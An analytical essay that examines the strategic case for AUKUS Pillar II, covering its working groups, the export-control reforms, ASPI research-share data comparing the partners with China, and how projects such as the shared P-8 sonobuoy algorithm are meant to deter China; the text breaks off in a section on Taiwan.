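# The strategic case for AUKUS Pillar II: technological edge and deterrence of China

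## What Pillar II is and how the three governments justify it

AUKUS is a security partnership through which Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States develop and share military technology. Their leaders at the time, Scott Morrison, Boris Johnson and Joe Biden, announced it in September 2021. Broinowski's *AUKUS Pillar 2*, a briefing for Australia's Parliamentary Library, notes that it is not a formal military alliance.

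The partners divide the work into two pillars. Pillar I provides Australia with conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines, the first in the early 2030s. Pillar II covers most of the other advanced technology that the three militaries want to build or share, such as underwater drones and software for finding submarines.

### The eight working groups

Officials coordinate much of Pillar II through working groups. *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)*, a report for the US Congressional Research Service (Nicastro, 2024), lists at least eight, six on technologies and two on supporting functions.

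| Working group | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undersea capabilities | Underwater systems other than crewed submarines | Launching an uncrewed vehicle from a submarine's torpedo tube and recovering it |
| Quantum technologies | Sensing, communication and computing that exploit quantum physics | Navigation that still works when an enemy jams GPS |
| Artificial intelligence and autonomy | Software that speeds up decisions or controls machines | Shared algorithms for data from sonobuoys, the floating sensors that patrol aircraft drop to listen for submarines |
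| Advanced cyber | Defending military networks and the firms connected to them | Security tools for companies that supply the three navies |
| Hypersonics and counter-hypersonics | Manoeuvring weapons that fly at five or more times the speed of sound, and defences against them | Joint flight tests |
| Electronic warfare | Using the radio spectrum and denying it to an enemy | Keeping radios and radars working under jamming |
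| Innovation | Moving commercial technology into military use faster | "Innovation challenges" that draw on companies in all three countries |
| Information sharing | Passing sensitive information between the governments | Opening up the secret data that the other seven groups need |

The list of Pillar II technologies has grown from four to six. In 2021 the leaders named cyber, artificial intelligence, quantum technologies and "additional undersea capabilities". They added hypersonics and electronic warfare in April 2022. The White House's *Joint Leaders Statement to Mark One Year of AUKUS* (2022) lists all six, as does the Australian Department of Defence today.

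Some of this work predates AUKUS. Broinowski traces Pillar II to The Technical Cooperation Program, an older research arrangement among the "Five Eyes" countries (the AUKUS three plus Canada and New Zealand), and Australia and the United States already had joint hypersonic flight programmes. The working groups' activities are also fairly conventional. They can exchange controlled technical information, swap staff, run joint research and trials, or buy equipment together. In November 2024, for instance, the three governments agreed to pool their money, test sites and experience for hypersonic testing (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon announces hypersonic testing pact with UK, Australia*).

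Outsiders find it hard to judge how much the groups have achieved, because they often cannot tell a secret project from an inactive one. The Pentagon said in December 2023 that many of the activities remain classified, and Nicastro found few public details about the hypersonics group. Undersea work is the best documented. In their September 2024 statement, the leaders said work was already under way on torpedo-tube launch and the sonobuoy algorithms, as was Maritime Big Play, a series of joint trials of uncrewed vessels.

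### Denial, punishment and integrated deterrence

The three governments justify Pillar II largely as a deterrent, a term that covers more than one idea. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making the attacker expect it to fail. For example, a government has little reason to launch an invasion fleet that it thinks will be sunk. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm that outweighs the gain, such as strikes on its own territory or the loss of its trade, even if the attack succeeds.

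Integrated deterrence was the Biden administration's term for deterring adversaries with all instruments of power, diplomatic and economic as well as military, and together with allies. Broinowski gives it as the purpose of AUKUS. *What is in Trump's new National Defense Strategy*, an Australian explainer from the United States Studies Centre, reports that some experts found the concept too vague to plan armed forces around. This matters for Pillar II because almost any joint project contributes to integrated deterrence if the term is broad enough. Deterrence by denial is a stricter standard, which a new sensor or weapon meets only if it changes what an attacker could expect to achieve.

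### The case in the governments' own documents

In the brief and general joint statement that founded the partnership, Biden, Morrison and Johnson (2021) invoked a "shared commitment to the international rules-based order" and promised to help sustain peace and stability in the Indo-Pacific. They also promised to share more information and technology and to integrate their defence science, industries and supply chains. The argument that Pillar II pools the three countries' resources comes from this second promise.

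Australia's announcement was more pointed. In *Australia to pursue nuclear-powered submarines through new trilateral enhanced security partnership*, Morrison and Dutton wrote that military modernisation in the region was proceeding at an unprecedented rate and that the "technological edge enjoyed by Australia and our partners is narrowing". They did not say whose modernisation they meant. The official claim about technological edge began with this admission that the edge was shrinking.

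By March 2023, the focus had shifted to submarines. The *Joint Leaders Statement On AUKUS*, issued by Albanese, Biden and Rishi Sunak, set out the plan for buying and building them in detail, but gave technology sharing and industrial integration one short paragraph. The statement described the aim as a "free and open Indo-Pacific that is secure and stable" and did not mention China.

The three governments also wrote AUKUS into their national strategies, though Nicastro's report shows that they described it differently. The 2022 US Indo-Pacific Strategy places AUKUS under the heading "Reinforce Deterrence", as a means of defending American interests and discouraging aggression. Britain's 2023 Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and defence policy, presents the partnership as a way for Britain and its allies to balance against "coercive behaviours" and preserve an open international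 order. Australia's 2024 National Defence Strategy calls AUKUS "essential" to giving the country's forces "impactful projection", meaning the ability to apply force well beyond its coast.

These purposes are compatible, but each has a different test of success. A better underwater drone could satisfy the Australian government by extending its navy's reach, without changing any of China's calculations.

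### Who names China

The launch announcement did not name China, but Axios (2021) called the partnership "a warning to China" the same day. Nicastro writes that official American statements on AUKUS have generally referred to abstract interests and goals and avoided particular threats, while senior officials and legislators have been much more direct.

Michael McCaul, a Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told the House in March 2023 that the United States faced "a generational challenge from the Chinese Communist Party". He said AUKUS would let the three countries defend the Indo-Pacific while "maintaining our technological and military superiority". The same month, Sunak announced the submarine plan alongside Biden and Albanese and listed "China's growing assertiveness" among the reasons to take defence more seriously. Morrison said in 2022 that AUKUS was partly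 a response to Chinese attempts to reshape the region and the world in ways that favoured autocracies. Kurt Campbell, the US deputy secretary of state, went further and linked AUKUS to Taiwan.

Remarks by individuals tend to be blunter than texts that all three governments have to agree on, even when the speaker is in office, as Sunak and Campbell both were. Supportive analysts are as blunt as McCaul. *The AUKUS Inflection*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that a successful AUKUS would send Beijing "a powerful deterrent message".

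Not naming China may be sensible diplomacy, but it makes the official case harder to test, because a government that names no rival need not say how far ahead of that rival it is or what it wants to stop the rival from doing. People who do name China disagree about how the partners compare with it. McCaul spoke of a superiority to maintain, Morrison and Dutton had written of a narrowing edge, and Broinowski describes the partners' task as reducing a "significant lead" that China already holds in emerging technologies with both civilian and military uses. These descriptions could all be right only if they refer to different technologies.

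### The justification under Trump

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 put all of AUKUS in doubt. That June the Pentagon opened a review of the pact, days after Albanese refused an American request to raise defence spending. Bourke, writing for the Australian news site The Nightly, quoted a US defence official who said the review was meant to align the previous administration's initiative with the "President's America First agenda".

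Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, led the review. He had criticised the plan to sell American submarines to Australia but still supported Pillar II, according to Shephard Media's *US to review AUKUS submarine partnership*. Pillar II was never the review's main target, and Breaking Defense's *Hegseth, counterparts praise AUKUS ‘commitment’ after Pentagon review* (2025) described the completed work as a review of Pillar I.

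Trump endorsed AUKUS at a White House meeting with Albanese in October 2025, before the Pentagon had finished reviewing it. In December the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had found ways to put the partnership "on the strongest possible footing", in line with Trump's guidance to move "full steam ahead" (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Endorses Aukus Security Pact After Five-Month Review*, 2025). Joe Courtney, a Democratic congressman and long-standing supporter of AUKUS, said that members of the House Armed Services Committee had read the findings and that the Pentagon had judged the pact to be in the American national interest (Wilson, *Pentagon's AUKUS review concludes with endorsement of agreement, lawmaker says*, 2025).

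The Pentagon did not publish the findings when it announced them, and Breaking Defense could not establish what changes, if any, Washington had asked for. The review is good evidence that the administration backs AUKUS, but much weaker evidence that the strategic reasoning is sound, because few people outside the governments and Congress have been able to examine that reasoning. Colby has since called the review the "best thing" for the partnership, according to a November summary in Newsroom America's *Breaking Defense reports AUKUS review praised, Australian Army littoral shift backed* (2026).

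The language changed with the administration. Pete Hegseth, who heads what is now the Department of War, praised AUKUS in December 2025 as a "practical application of hard power", according to Olay's Pentagon news report, *Hegseth Hosts AUKUS Meeting With Australia, U.K. Counterparts*. A month later, in his covering memorandum to the department's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), Hegseth dismissed the rules-based international order as a "cloud-castle" abstraction. Biden, Morrison and Johnson had opened their founding statement by appealing to that order.

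The new strategy openly commits the department to deterring China "through strength, not confrontation". It plans to do this by denial, which means a defence strong enough to make aggression fail along the First Island Chain, the line of islands off the East Asian coast that includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. In the passages on China, the department asks allies to spend more and contribute more to this defence, but does not mention AUKUS. It also promises to favour "model allies", those that spend enough and visibly do more in their own regions, with arms sales, industrial collaboration and intelligence. This would make the kind of cooperation that Pillar II offers partly a reward for spending, which is not how the leaders presented it in 2021.

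The United States Studies Centre sees more continuity in US policy than the rhetoric suggests, because Washington still needs capable allies to keep a favourable military balance in Asia and has kept AUKUS going for that reason. The change in Canberra is smaller. The Australian Department of Defence now says Pillar II's mission is to speed up advanced capabilities "with a particular focus on near-term warfighting objectives". It links Pillar II to the 2026 National Defence Strategy, which it says aims to strengthen Australia's capacity to defend itself in a more dangerous world.

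On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers met in Singapore and announced the first signature project, a jointly funded programme for the payloads of uncrewed undersea vehicles. Their speeches, in the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026), promoted the project to different audiences. Hegseth talked about getting advanced capabilities to "our war fighters" and welcomed the willingness of Australia and Britain to share more of the burden. Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, stressed that the three countries were "putting real money behind a capability" and that forces would have it the following year.

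John Healey, for Britain, had the harder task of explaining why a European power was paying for security in the Pacific. He said that Indo-Pacific and Euro-Atlantic security are "indivisible", and pointed to the undersea cables and pipelines that daily life in Britain depends on, and to new jobs at home. He also conceded that for too long the partners had "talked too much and delivered too little".

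None of the three mentioned China. Nor does the account of the meeting in the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026), although it lists strike and anti-submarine warfare among the project's uses. Five years on, the joint texts still do not name China, but the ministers now promise equipment by a set date. Outside assessments have also shifted towards delivery. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a December policy brief for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that the partners should measure success by how soon forces receive something that meets an agreed need, not by the number of demonstrations.

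The official documents supply three of the main claims for Pillar II. The fourth, which compares it with the submarines, comes mostly from analysts and legislators. Some of them expect Pillar II to produce results while Pillar I is still decades from completion, and some would give it priority as a multiplier of the forces that the three countries already have. The claims are these:

1. Pillar II keeps the three countries technologically ahead of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, or at least level with it.
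2. By pooling research and industry, the partners can develop and produce what they could not manage as well or as quickly alone.
3. The resulting capabilities help to deter China from using force in the Indo-Pacific.
4. Pillar II may matter more than the submarines.

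## Keeping pace with China by pooling research and industry

Supporters of Pillar II argue that China now does so much advanced research that Australia, Britain and the United States can keep up only by combining their efforts. They most often cite the Critical Technology Tracker, in which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, ranks countries by their scientific papers. CSIS's *AUKUS Pillar Two* (2023) cites the tracker in arguing that Pillar II "may have arrived just in time". The Japan Times reported the same findings as a reason for Western allies to pool their research.

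The tracker is good evidence that China has built a very large research base, but much weaker evidence that pooling would close the gap. Some of the better arguments for working together concern export rules, test ranges and missile factories, which the tracker does not measure.

### What the tracker counts

ASPI started the tracker in March 2023 with 44 technologies and added seven more in June for a study of Pillar II. The three governments had published few details of their plans, so ASPI picked 23 technologies it considered relevant.

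ASPI's *AUKUS RELEVANT TECHNOLOGIES*, the table from the study, draws on 2.2 million papers from 2018 to 2022. For each technology, ASPI searched a database of academic journals and selected the most-cited 10% of papers, which it calls high-impact research. It split the credit for each paper equally among the authors, so each of five authors earned a fifth of a paper for their country. It then calculated each country's share of the total.

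China came first in 19 of the 23 technologies. The United States led in the other four: quantum computing, quantum sensors, chip design and natural language processing (software that works with human language). Adding the British and Australian shares to the American one put the partners ahead in four more: robotics, autonomous systems, protective cybersecurity and "adversarial AI", which includes reverse-engineering other people's AI systems. That gave them the lead in eight technologies, about a third of the list. They trailed in quantum communications, machine learning and data analytics but had at least 70% of China's share, so by a looser standard they were competitive in about half the list.

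### What happens when the shares are added

Pooling research does little against a lead as large as China's in hypersonic detection and tracking. China produced 73.3% of the high-impact research in this field and the United States 14.1%, a ratio of about 5.2 to 1. Britain and Australia add 4.6 percentage points, which brings the three partners to 18.7% and cuts the ratio to about 3.9 to 1. Recruiting more allies would not have closed the gap, since all countries outside China together produced only 26.7%.

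In advanced robotics the same sum changes the ranking. China had 27.9% and the United States 24.6%, and British and Australian research lifted the partners to 33.0%. Five other technologies from ASPI's table fill in the range:

| Technology | China | United States | Three partners | China to US | China to three partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous underwater vehicles | 56.9% | 9.5% | 14.3% | 6.0 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 |
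| Hypersonic detection and tracking | 73.3% | 14.1% | 18.7% | 5.2 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Electronic warfare | 46.5% | 14.3% | 19.9% | 3.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Machine learning | 33.2% | 17.9% | 24.5% | 1.9 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Protective cybersecurity | 22.3% | 16.8% | 27.8% | 1.3 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Advanced robotics | 27.9% | 24.6% | 33.0% | 1.1 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Quantum computing | 15.0% | 33.9% | 42.8% | 0.4 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 |

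Pooling put the partners ahead of China only in technologies where the United States was already close behind. Of the seven technologies in the table, autonomous underwater vehicles still had the widest gap after pooling, and all ten leading institutions in that field were Chinese. That is awkward because the partners later chose undersea drones for Pillar II's signature project.

China has since pulled further ahead. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), a December article on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, put China first in 66 of 74 technologies. The Strategist's 2026 update, published under the same title, raised the figure to 69. The United States lost its lead in three fields, including natural language processing.

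ASPI also warns of a "high" risk of a Chinese monopoly when China publishes more than three times as much high-impact research as the next country and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. By 2026, 41 technologies met both conditions, up from 33 in the previous update. In each of the 41, every AUKUS partner publishes less than a third as much high-impact research as China, so the three partners' combined share is smaller than China's. The 41 include robotics and autonomous systems, two of the four fields in which pooling had put the partners ahead in 2023.

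The three partners have also become a less obvious group for pooling research and industry. Britain ranked in the top five in 40 technologies in 2026, down from 48, while India had overtaken the United States for second place in 16. ASPI's researchers had already suggested in The Strategist's *AUKUS* (2023) that a slightly larger group would do better, and mentioned Canada, Japan and India. The 2026 article still recommends research alliances, but for Australia it singles out Horizon Europe, the European Union's research fund.

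### From papers to military strength

ASPI offers the tracker as an early sign of what a country may be able to do later, but accepts that a country with more highly cited papers does not necessarily have better weapons.

One problem is that armed forces and their suppliers keep some of their most important work secret, so it never appears in journals where others could cite it. The Strategist acknowledges this but argues that most of the capacity to innovate in these fields is civilian. That argument is stronger for AI and quantum computing than for sonar or electronic warfare.

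ASPI also supports its method with evidence that inventors use highly cited research, reporting that patents cite 80% of the top 0.01% of papers and 40% of the top 1%. But that share falls quickly as the group widens, and the tracker counts the top 10%.

The importance of a research lead also depends on the technology. In hypersonics, according to The Strategist, China leads from research through to production. Its many papers on advanced aircraft engines, by contrast, reflected an effort to fix a weakness, since China relied almost entirely on American and Swedish companies for the steel in high-performance engine bearings. Iran has ranked third for a decade in research on air-independent propulsion, which lets non-nuclear submarines stay submerged for weeks, but few people would rank it third as a submarine power. Britain and the United States have little reason to compete in that field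 because all their submarines are nuclear-powered, yet ASPI counts it among the 23.

In generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and coding agents, outsiders can check ASPI's research rankings against finished products. In December 2025, ASPI ranked China first in generative AI research, with a high risk of monopoly. Yet in November 2026 the strongest public models were American, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the leading companies publish little about how they build their best systems. Another is that those systems need enormous computing power as well as good ideas. ASPI's figures suggest that Chinese models may yet catch up, but a forecast of future strength does not show that the partners are behind today.

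Even if papers were a perfect measure, adding up national shares would not show that cooperation works. The 18.7% in hypersonic detection consists of papers that researchers in the three countries had already written, many of them before AUKUS existed. Pillar II has to make those countries produce more, or produce it sooner, than they would have anyway. USSC, the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, asked how the partners would go beyond the scientific cooperation they already had, bilaterally and through the Five Eyes. USSC's *AUKUS status update* notes, for example, that Australia and the United States agreed in 2020, a year before AUKUS, to develop and test prototype hypersonic cruise missiles.

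CSIS warned that multinational development and purchasing programmes fail more often than they succeed, but it thought AUKUS had better prospects than most because the three countries trust one another and think alike about strategy.

CSIS also described an opportunity for closer cooperation at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. One laboratory there reprogrammed the electronic warfare systems of British and Australian F-35 fighters, while an American squadron did the same for American F-35s. Regulations made it extremely difficult for the two groups of engineers to work together, although they could do so without new research if permitted.

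### Trading without licences

Much of the permission the partners need comes under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules that control exports of military technology. The rules cover technical data and advice as well as equipment, and they normally require a licence from the State Department. A British company also needs American approval to pass an American component to an Australian company.

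CSIS estimated in 2023 that Britain spent at least half a billion dollars a year on complying with ITAR, nearly 1% of its defence budget. The rules also encouraged companies to keep Americans out of their projects. The Australian arm of Anduril, an American weapons maker, hoped to build hundreds of "ITAR-free" autonomous submarines.

Congress opened the way to an exemption in December 2023 through the annual defence authorisation act, and the State Department brought it into force on 1 September 2024. *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the matching changes in Britain and Australia. Britain issued an open general licence, which took effect on the same day as the American exemption and lets firms export to the other two countries without applying each time. Australia amended its defence trade law in 2024,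 and the accompanying offences applied from March 2025. The United States had separately removed many licence requirements for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, in April 2024.

The State Department published its final rule in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. A transfer qualifies for the main exemption only if it meets all these conditions:

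- It takes place to or within the territory of the three countries.
- Everyone involved is a US firm registered with the State Department, a national government body, or a British or Australian "authorised user" that the governments have vetted.
- The item is not on the list of excluded technologies.
- The value stays below the level at which the State Department must notify Congress.
- The deal does not involve making "significant military equipment" abroad.

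A single unapproved subcontractor disqualifies a transaction. But by December 2025, more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become authorised users. After firms complained about the territorial limit, the State Department added a separate exemption for equipment that supports the three countries' forces on deployment.

In a three-month sample, the department found that the excluded list would have ruled out about 18% of licence requests for Australia and Britain. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. This is a substantial improvement on paper, but the 18% figure doesn't account for the importance of each request, and the list includes the most sensitive technology. The number of authorised users is also a poor measure of collaboration, since a firm can join without collaborating any more than before.

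Some firms seem to have done roughly that. In February 2026, senior Australian and American officials exchanged letters encouraging companies to use the exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026). The letters did not change the law, and officials would have had little reason to write them if companies were already using the exemptions confidently.

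### The excluded technologies

The list of excluded technologies has been contentious from the start. When the State Department consulted on the exemption, several respondents asked it to shorten the list to help Pillar II. The department made some cuts but kept items that the law required it to exclude or that it thought needed individual review for national security reasons (Federal Register, 2024). It refused to make an exception for the F-35, which the US government already supervises closely. A month after the exemption took effect, two senior House Republicans warned that the remaining restrictions could hinder competition with China, as Robertson reported in *House leaders urge White House to share more tech with Australia, UK* (2024).

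One entry especially important to Pillar II excludes classified payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles and classified techniques for making those vehicles harder to detect. An industry respondent objected that this part of the list would disrupt both pillars, but the State Department declined to change it in the final rule. Five months later, the three defence ministers chose payloads for these vehicles as their first signature project.

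At the same meeting, in May 2026, the ministers promised "expeditious and practical steps" to narrow the list, according to the Australian Submarine Agency. Two days later, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs noted that this was a political commitment and that no amendment had been published. The partners' main trade reform therefore did not fully cover their flagship project, and the firm warned that without an amendment the most sensitive work might have to go through ordinary licensing. That may overstate the obstacle, because the State Department says some of this technology can be transferred under another exemption, which covers transfers by or for the US government.

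### Test ranges, missiles and prize money

Flight testing makes a stronger case for pooling hypersonic work than research papers do. At five times the speed of sound, a vehicle covers roughly 100 kilometres a minute, so engineers need very long ranges, and every flight is expensive. CSIS puts the joint fund behind the November 2024 testing pact at $252 million for six test campaigns by 2028, an average of $42 million each. A country that gains access to a range or flight data it would otherwise have lacked benefits, whatever China's share of published research. The pact's value, though, depends on which tests the partners would have flown without AUKUS.

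Joint production addresses a different weakness: the partners may run out of weapons they already know how to make. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made this argument to an Australian audience in *Chairman Gallagher Keynote Address* (2023). In a Taiwan wargame his committee had run that spring, the American side used up most of its key munitions within six days. He wanted the partners to produce the next generation of long-range missiles together under Pillar II, with new explosives and propellants that would make their supply chains less dependent on China. He called for a "crash program" that could strengthen deterrence while Australia waited for its submarines.

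One unclassified wargame cannot show how long American stocks would last, because the result depends on what the designers assumed, and they set the game four years in the future. But the case for a second production line does not depend on the exact number of days. A second line helps in a long war even if it adds nothing to the partners' technological edge, and Australian factories can contribute without a scientific breakthrough.

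It is less clear that Pillar II is the right framework for producing missiles jointly. The joint production of guided rockets for ground launchers that Gallagher welcomed in his speech came from bilateral talks between Australia and the United States. Australia runs its missile manufacturing through a separate programme, the Guided Weapons and Explosive Ordnance Enterprise. The partners did say in 2024 that they would pursue long-range missiles and artillery under Pillar II, as Nicastro records. However, the licence exemption is of limited help because it does not cover making significant military equipment abroad, a category that includes guided missiles. Some missile parts are also on the excluded list because of an international agreement to limit the spread of missile technology. Gallagher had called for ITAR reform to help joint production, but the reform that followed left out much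 of what he wanted to produce.

The Maritime Innovation Challenge pools research and industry on a much smaller scale. In this competition, part of Pillar II's innovation work, the governments invite companies to propose technology for a military problem and pay the winners to develop it. In the 2025 round, they sought better ways to control undersea systems and make them work together. CSIS criticised the round for offering no more than $8 million and for being split into three contests, each run by a different national agency, instead of one.

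In May 2026 Britain announced its four winning suppliers, which shared £3 million. Three were British, including a microconsultancy in Dorchester. The fourth, MSI Transducers, is based near Boston, so some British money went to the United States. The awards averaged £750,000 per company, which pays for early development but not for a fleet.

In his December 2026 policy brief for ASPI, Bryce Barros argues that the partners should start with a military problem they share and check whether existing equipment, different tactics or better links between their forces would solve it. They would then focus their joint research on the remaining gaps. Under this approach, China's lead in a particular field would not by itself be a reason to start a Pillar II project there.

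## How the technologies are meant to deter China

A joint project can solve a real military problem without deterring anyone. Deterrence also requires Chinese leaders to decide against using force, at least partly because of what the partners have built. Supporters seldom spell out how the technology leads to that decision, but their arguments depend on four steps:

1. The partners develop something useful that they would not have had as soon, or as cheaply, alone. This fails if trials go well but nobody acts on the results, a risk that Barros raises in his brief for ASPI.
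2. Their forces receive it in useful numbers and can operate it together. This fails if only one country buys it, or if secrecy rules keep each country's data apart.
3. The PLA's task becomes harder. This fails if the PLA has a cheap answer, such as decoys, jamming or quieter submarines.
4. Chinese leaders learn of the change, believe the partners would use the new equipment against them, and decide that an attack is no longer worth it. This fails if they never hear of it, if they doubt the partners' resolve, or if they want Taiwan badly enough to accept worse odds.

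Outsiders can partly check the first two steps by looking at contracts, exercises and equipment in service. Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, which happens in Beijing.

### What each capability would do

Geography explains much of the partners' choice of technologies. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that China's defences will make it very difficult for American surface ships to operate within 2,000 km of the Chinese mainland (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Taiwan is well inside that distance. The partners therefore want systems that work from farther away, stay hidden, or are cheap enough to lose.

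Shared sensors and faster decisions would deter China by making a surprise attack harder. An invasion fleet is most exposed while loading and crossing, so detecting it even a few hours earlier matters. At a British army experiment in March 2026, a shared command hub passed drone and sensor data between the three countries in near real time, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*. The partners are also building three radars to track objects in deep space, which would help them notice a threat to their satellites.

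Dispersed uncrewed vehicles would give the PLA more targets to find and destroy. In October 2024, operators in the United States controlled uncrewed systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, while operators at Jervis Bay controlled others off the American coast. If forces could do this in wartime, destroying one control centre would not disable the vehicles. In July 2025 the partners used autonomous aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay in Queensland. China would need to make such a landing to conquer Taiwan, so this trial was closer than most to the problem supporters have in mind. But the strikes were simulated, and a real invasion fleet would have its own jammers and missiles.

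Undersea vehicles could extend the reach of the partners' existing submarines. The defence ministers said in their *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement* (Australian Department of Defence, 2023) that vehicles launched from torpedo tubes would carry out strikes as well as surveillance. A submarine could send one into water too shallow or too closely watched for the submarine itself, and the PLA would have to search for both. ASPI's *Undersea power* (2026) cautions that undersea power depends on several systems working together, including the people and infrastructure that support the vehicles.

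The partners have also practised using these vehicles to protect undersea infrastructure. A vehicle watching a cable may not be able to stop a saboteur, but it could help identify one, making retaliation more likely. This would be closer to deterrence by punishment than by denial.

Long-range missiles could deter by denial if aimed at transport ships, or by punishment if aimed at the mainland, but targeting the mainland would carry a much greater risk of escalation. Hypersonic missiles would leave the defender less time to react. The partners made the first flight under their hypersonic testing pact in July 2025. Such flights test concepts and components, so their deterrent value depends on someone turning the results into weapons and buying enough of them.

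### The P-8 algorithm

The best-documented example is software for the P-8A Poseidon, a patrol aircraft that all three countries fly. To hunt a submarine, the crew drops a pattern of sonobuoys into the sea. Each buoy picks up underwater sound and radios it to the aircraft, where operators try to tell a submarine's machinery from waves, whales and merchant ships. A large pattern can pick up more sound than a few operators can follow closely.

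The software analyses and classifies this acoustic data, including data from buoys that the other two countries have dropped. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025), Captain Adam Allica, an Australian project lead, says it helps the crew to locate and identify a submarine faster than human operators could alone. Wing Commander Kate Conroy describes the AI as a helper, and the crew still decides what to do.

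Agreeing to share the data was probably harder than sharing the software. Sonobuoy data reveals what a country can detect, where it has placed its buoys and which submarines it is tracking. Breaking Defense's *P-8 ‘trilateral algorithm’ to hit field this year* (2024) describes such data as highly sensitive even among the Five Eyes countries.

Progress has been slower than the Pentagon expected. Dstl (2023), the British defence ministry's research laboratory, announced that British algorithms had processed data on American patrol aircraft for the first time. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office managed the AUKUS work, expected the partners to field the shared algorithm by the end of 2024. Engineers tested new versions of the AI against each other in an American exercise in March 2025, and an Australian P-8 first flew with it that July. In June 2026 the jointly developed algorithms were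 still only "planned to be flown" on Britain's P-8s, according to a minister's answer in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Boeing P-8* (2026).

In a hypothetical mission, a Chinese attack submarine has to travel 600 nautical miles, from the South China Sea into the Philippine Sea, to intercept American ships heading for Taiwan. An Australian P-8 has laid buoys across the submarine's route and detects a faint sound, but has to go home to refuel. An American P-8 takes over, and the shared software lets its crew process the sound from the Australian buoys already in the water. Without the software, the crew might have to lay new buoys and start the search again.

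The submarine's captain cannot tell how much the aircraft has heard, but has to assume that any allied crew can use any allied buoy. The captain would naturally slow down, because submarines are quieter at low speed. Slowing from 15 knots to 5 would lengthen the journey from 40 hours to five days, and the American ships may have passed by then. If so, the aircraft would have spoiled the mission without dropping a torpedo. PLA planners who expected this often would have to send more submarines or send them earlier, which could give away the attack.

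However, the software cannot find a submarine that the buoys did not hear, and it does not add any aircraft. In 2024 the United States had 120 P-8s, Australia 12 and Britain nine, so the Americans could draw on at most 17.5% more aircraft by working with both partners. Australia and Britain have much more to gain. The P-8 is also based on an airliner and would be an easy target for Chinese fighters, so the software would help more in the open Pacific than in the Taiwan Strait. The official announcements give no detection or false-alarm rates, and frequent false alarms could waste the crew's time while a real submarine got past.

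### What the partners want to deter

Sarah Tzinieris, a research fellow at King's College London, judges deterrence by capability, credibility and communication. In RUSI's *Implications of Advanced Capabilities Within the AUKUS Pact on Deterrence*, she argues that AUKUS embodies a commitment to act together and to send forces far from home, which signals to adversaries that they should expect a forceful response.

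That reading is generous, given that the partnership has no mutual defence clause. Tzinieris herself sees another weakness in the partners' failure to adequately define AUKUS's deterrence value or formally state the aim of containing China.

The Strategist's *AUKUS and deterrence* (2025) develops this objection with four examples of what the partners might want to prevent: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, a blockade of Taiwan, the use of maritime militias in disputed waters, and transfers of sensitive military technology to proxies. Each would need different tools. The P-8 algorithm could help against submarines enforcing a blockade, but it would not protect a power grid from hackers. Militia boats often operate in plain sight, so finding them is not the main difficulty. The Strategist warns that if the partners do not choose what to prevent, they may build what is technically feasible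 instead of what they need. The United States Studies Centre's *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II* reports a similar complaint, that Pillar II is a "solution in search of a problem".

One reply is that the governments may have made these choices in private. The ministers said in 2023 that a council led by the three countries' deputy military chiefs identifies their common requirements. A private list of priorities can guide spending, but Beijing learns nothing from a list it cannot see. A second reply is that vagueness can be useful, since a published list of forbidden acts would also show Beijing which acts the three countries would tolerate. The Strategist accepts that ambiguity can work, but only if adversaries have "something clear to fear".

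### Secret programmes as signals

Writing for CSIS in 2025, Abraham Denmark, a former AUKUS adviser to the US secretary of defense, and Charles Edel, a former State Department planner, argued that AUKUS work could create "strategic and operational dilemmas" for the PLA. The submarine in the P-8 example faces such a dilemma because it must either travel fast and risk being heard or travel slowly and arrive too late.

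But a dilemma deters China only if China expects to face it, and many Pillar II activities are classified. Denmark and Edel seem to recognise this problem, because they urge the partners to consider how to get this work "on the PLA's radar", especially under Pillar II.

The partners could reveal that a system exists but hide how well it works. They have roughly done this with the P-8 software, disclosing the aircraft and exercises involved but not the software's performance. This is probably the best compromise, because publishing the details would help the PLA design countermeasures, while a completely secret system might help win a war but could not help prevent one unless Chinese intelligence discovered it.

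But demonstrations lose their value if the equipment never enters service. Denmark and Edel wanted the partners to concentrate on autonomy, long-range strike and integrated air defence, and to pick two or three visible projects. More than a year later, *AUKUS Turns Five* (Edel, 2026) still described the partnership as unproven "scaffolding for deterrence".

### Australia's commitment in a war over Taiwan

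Campbell linked AUKUS to Taiwan in April 2024, at the Center for a New American Security in Washington. He said that submarines from several countries, working closely together and able to strike from long distances, would have "enormous implications" in many scenarios, including "cross-strait circumstances". He was talking about Pillar I. He separately called Pillar II some of the partnership's most important work and said he wanted it to produce applied results, not general research, but he did not tie it to Taiwan.

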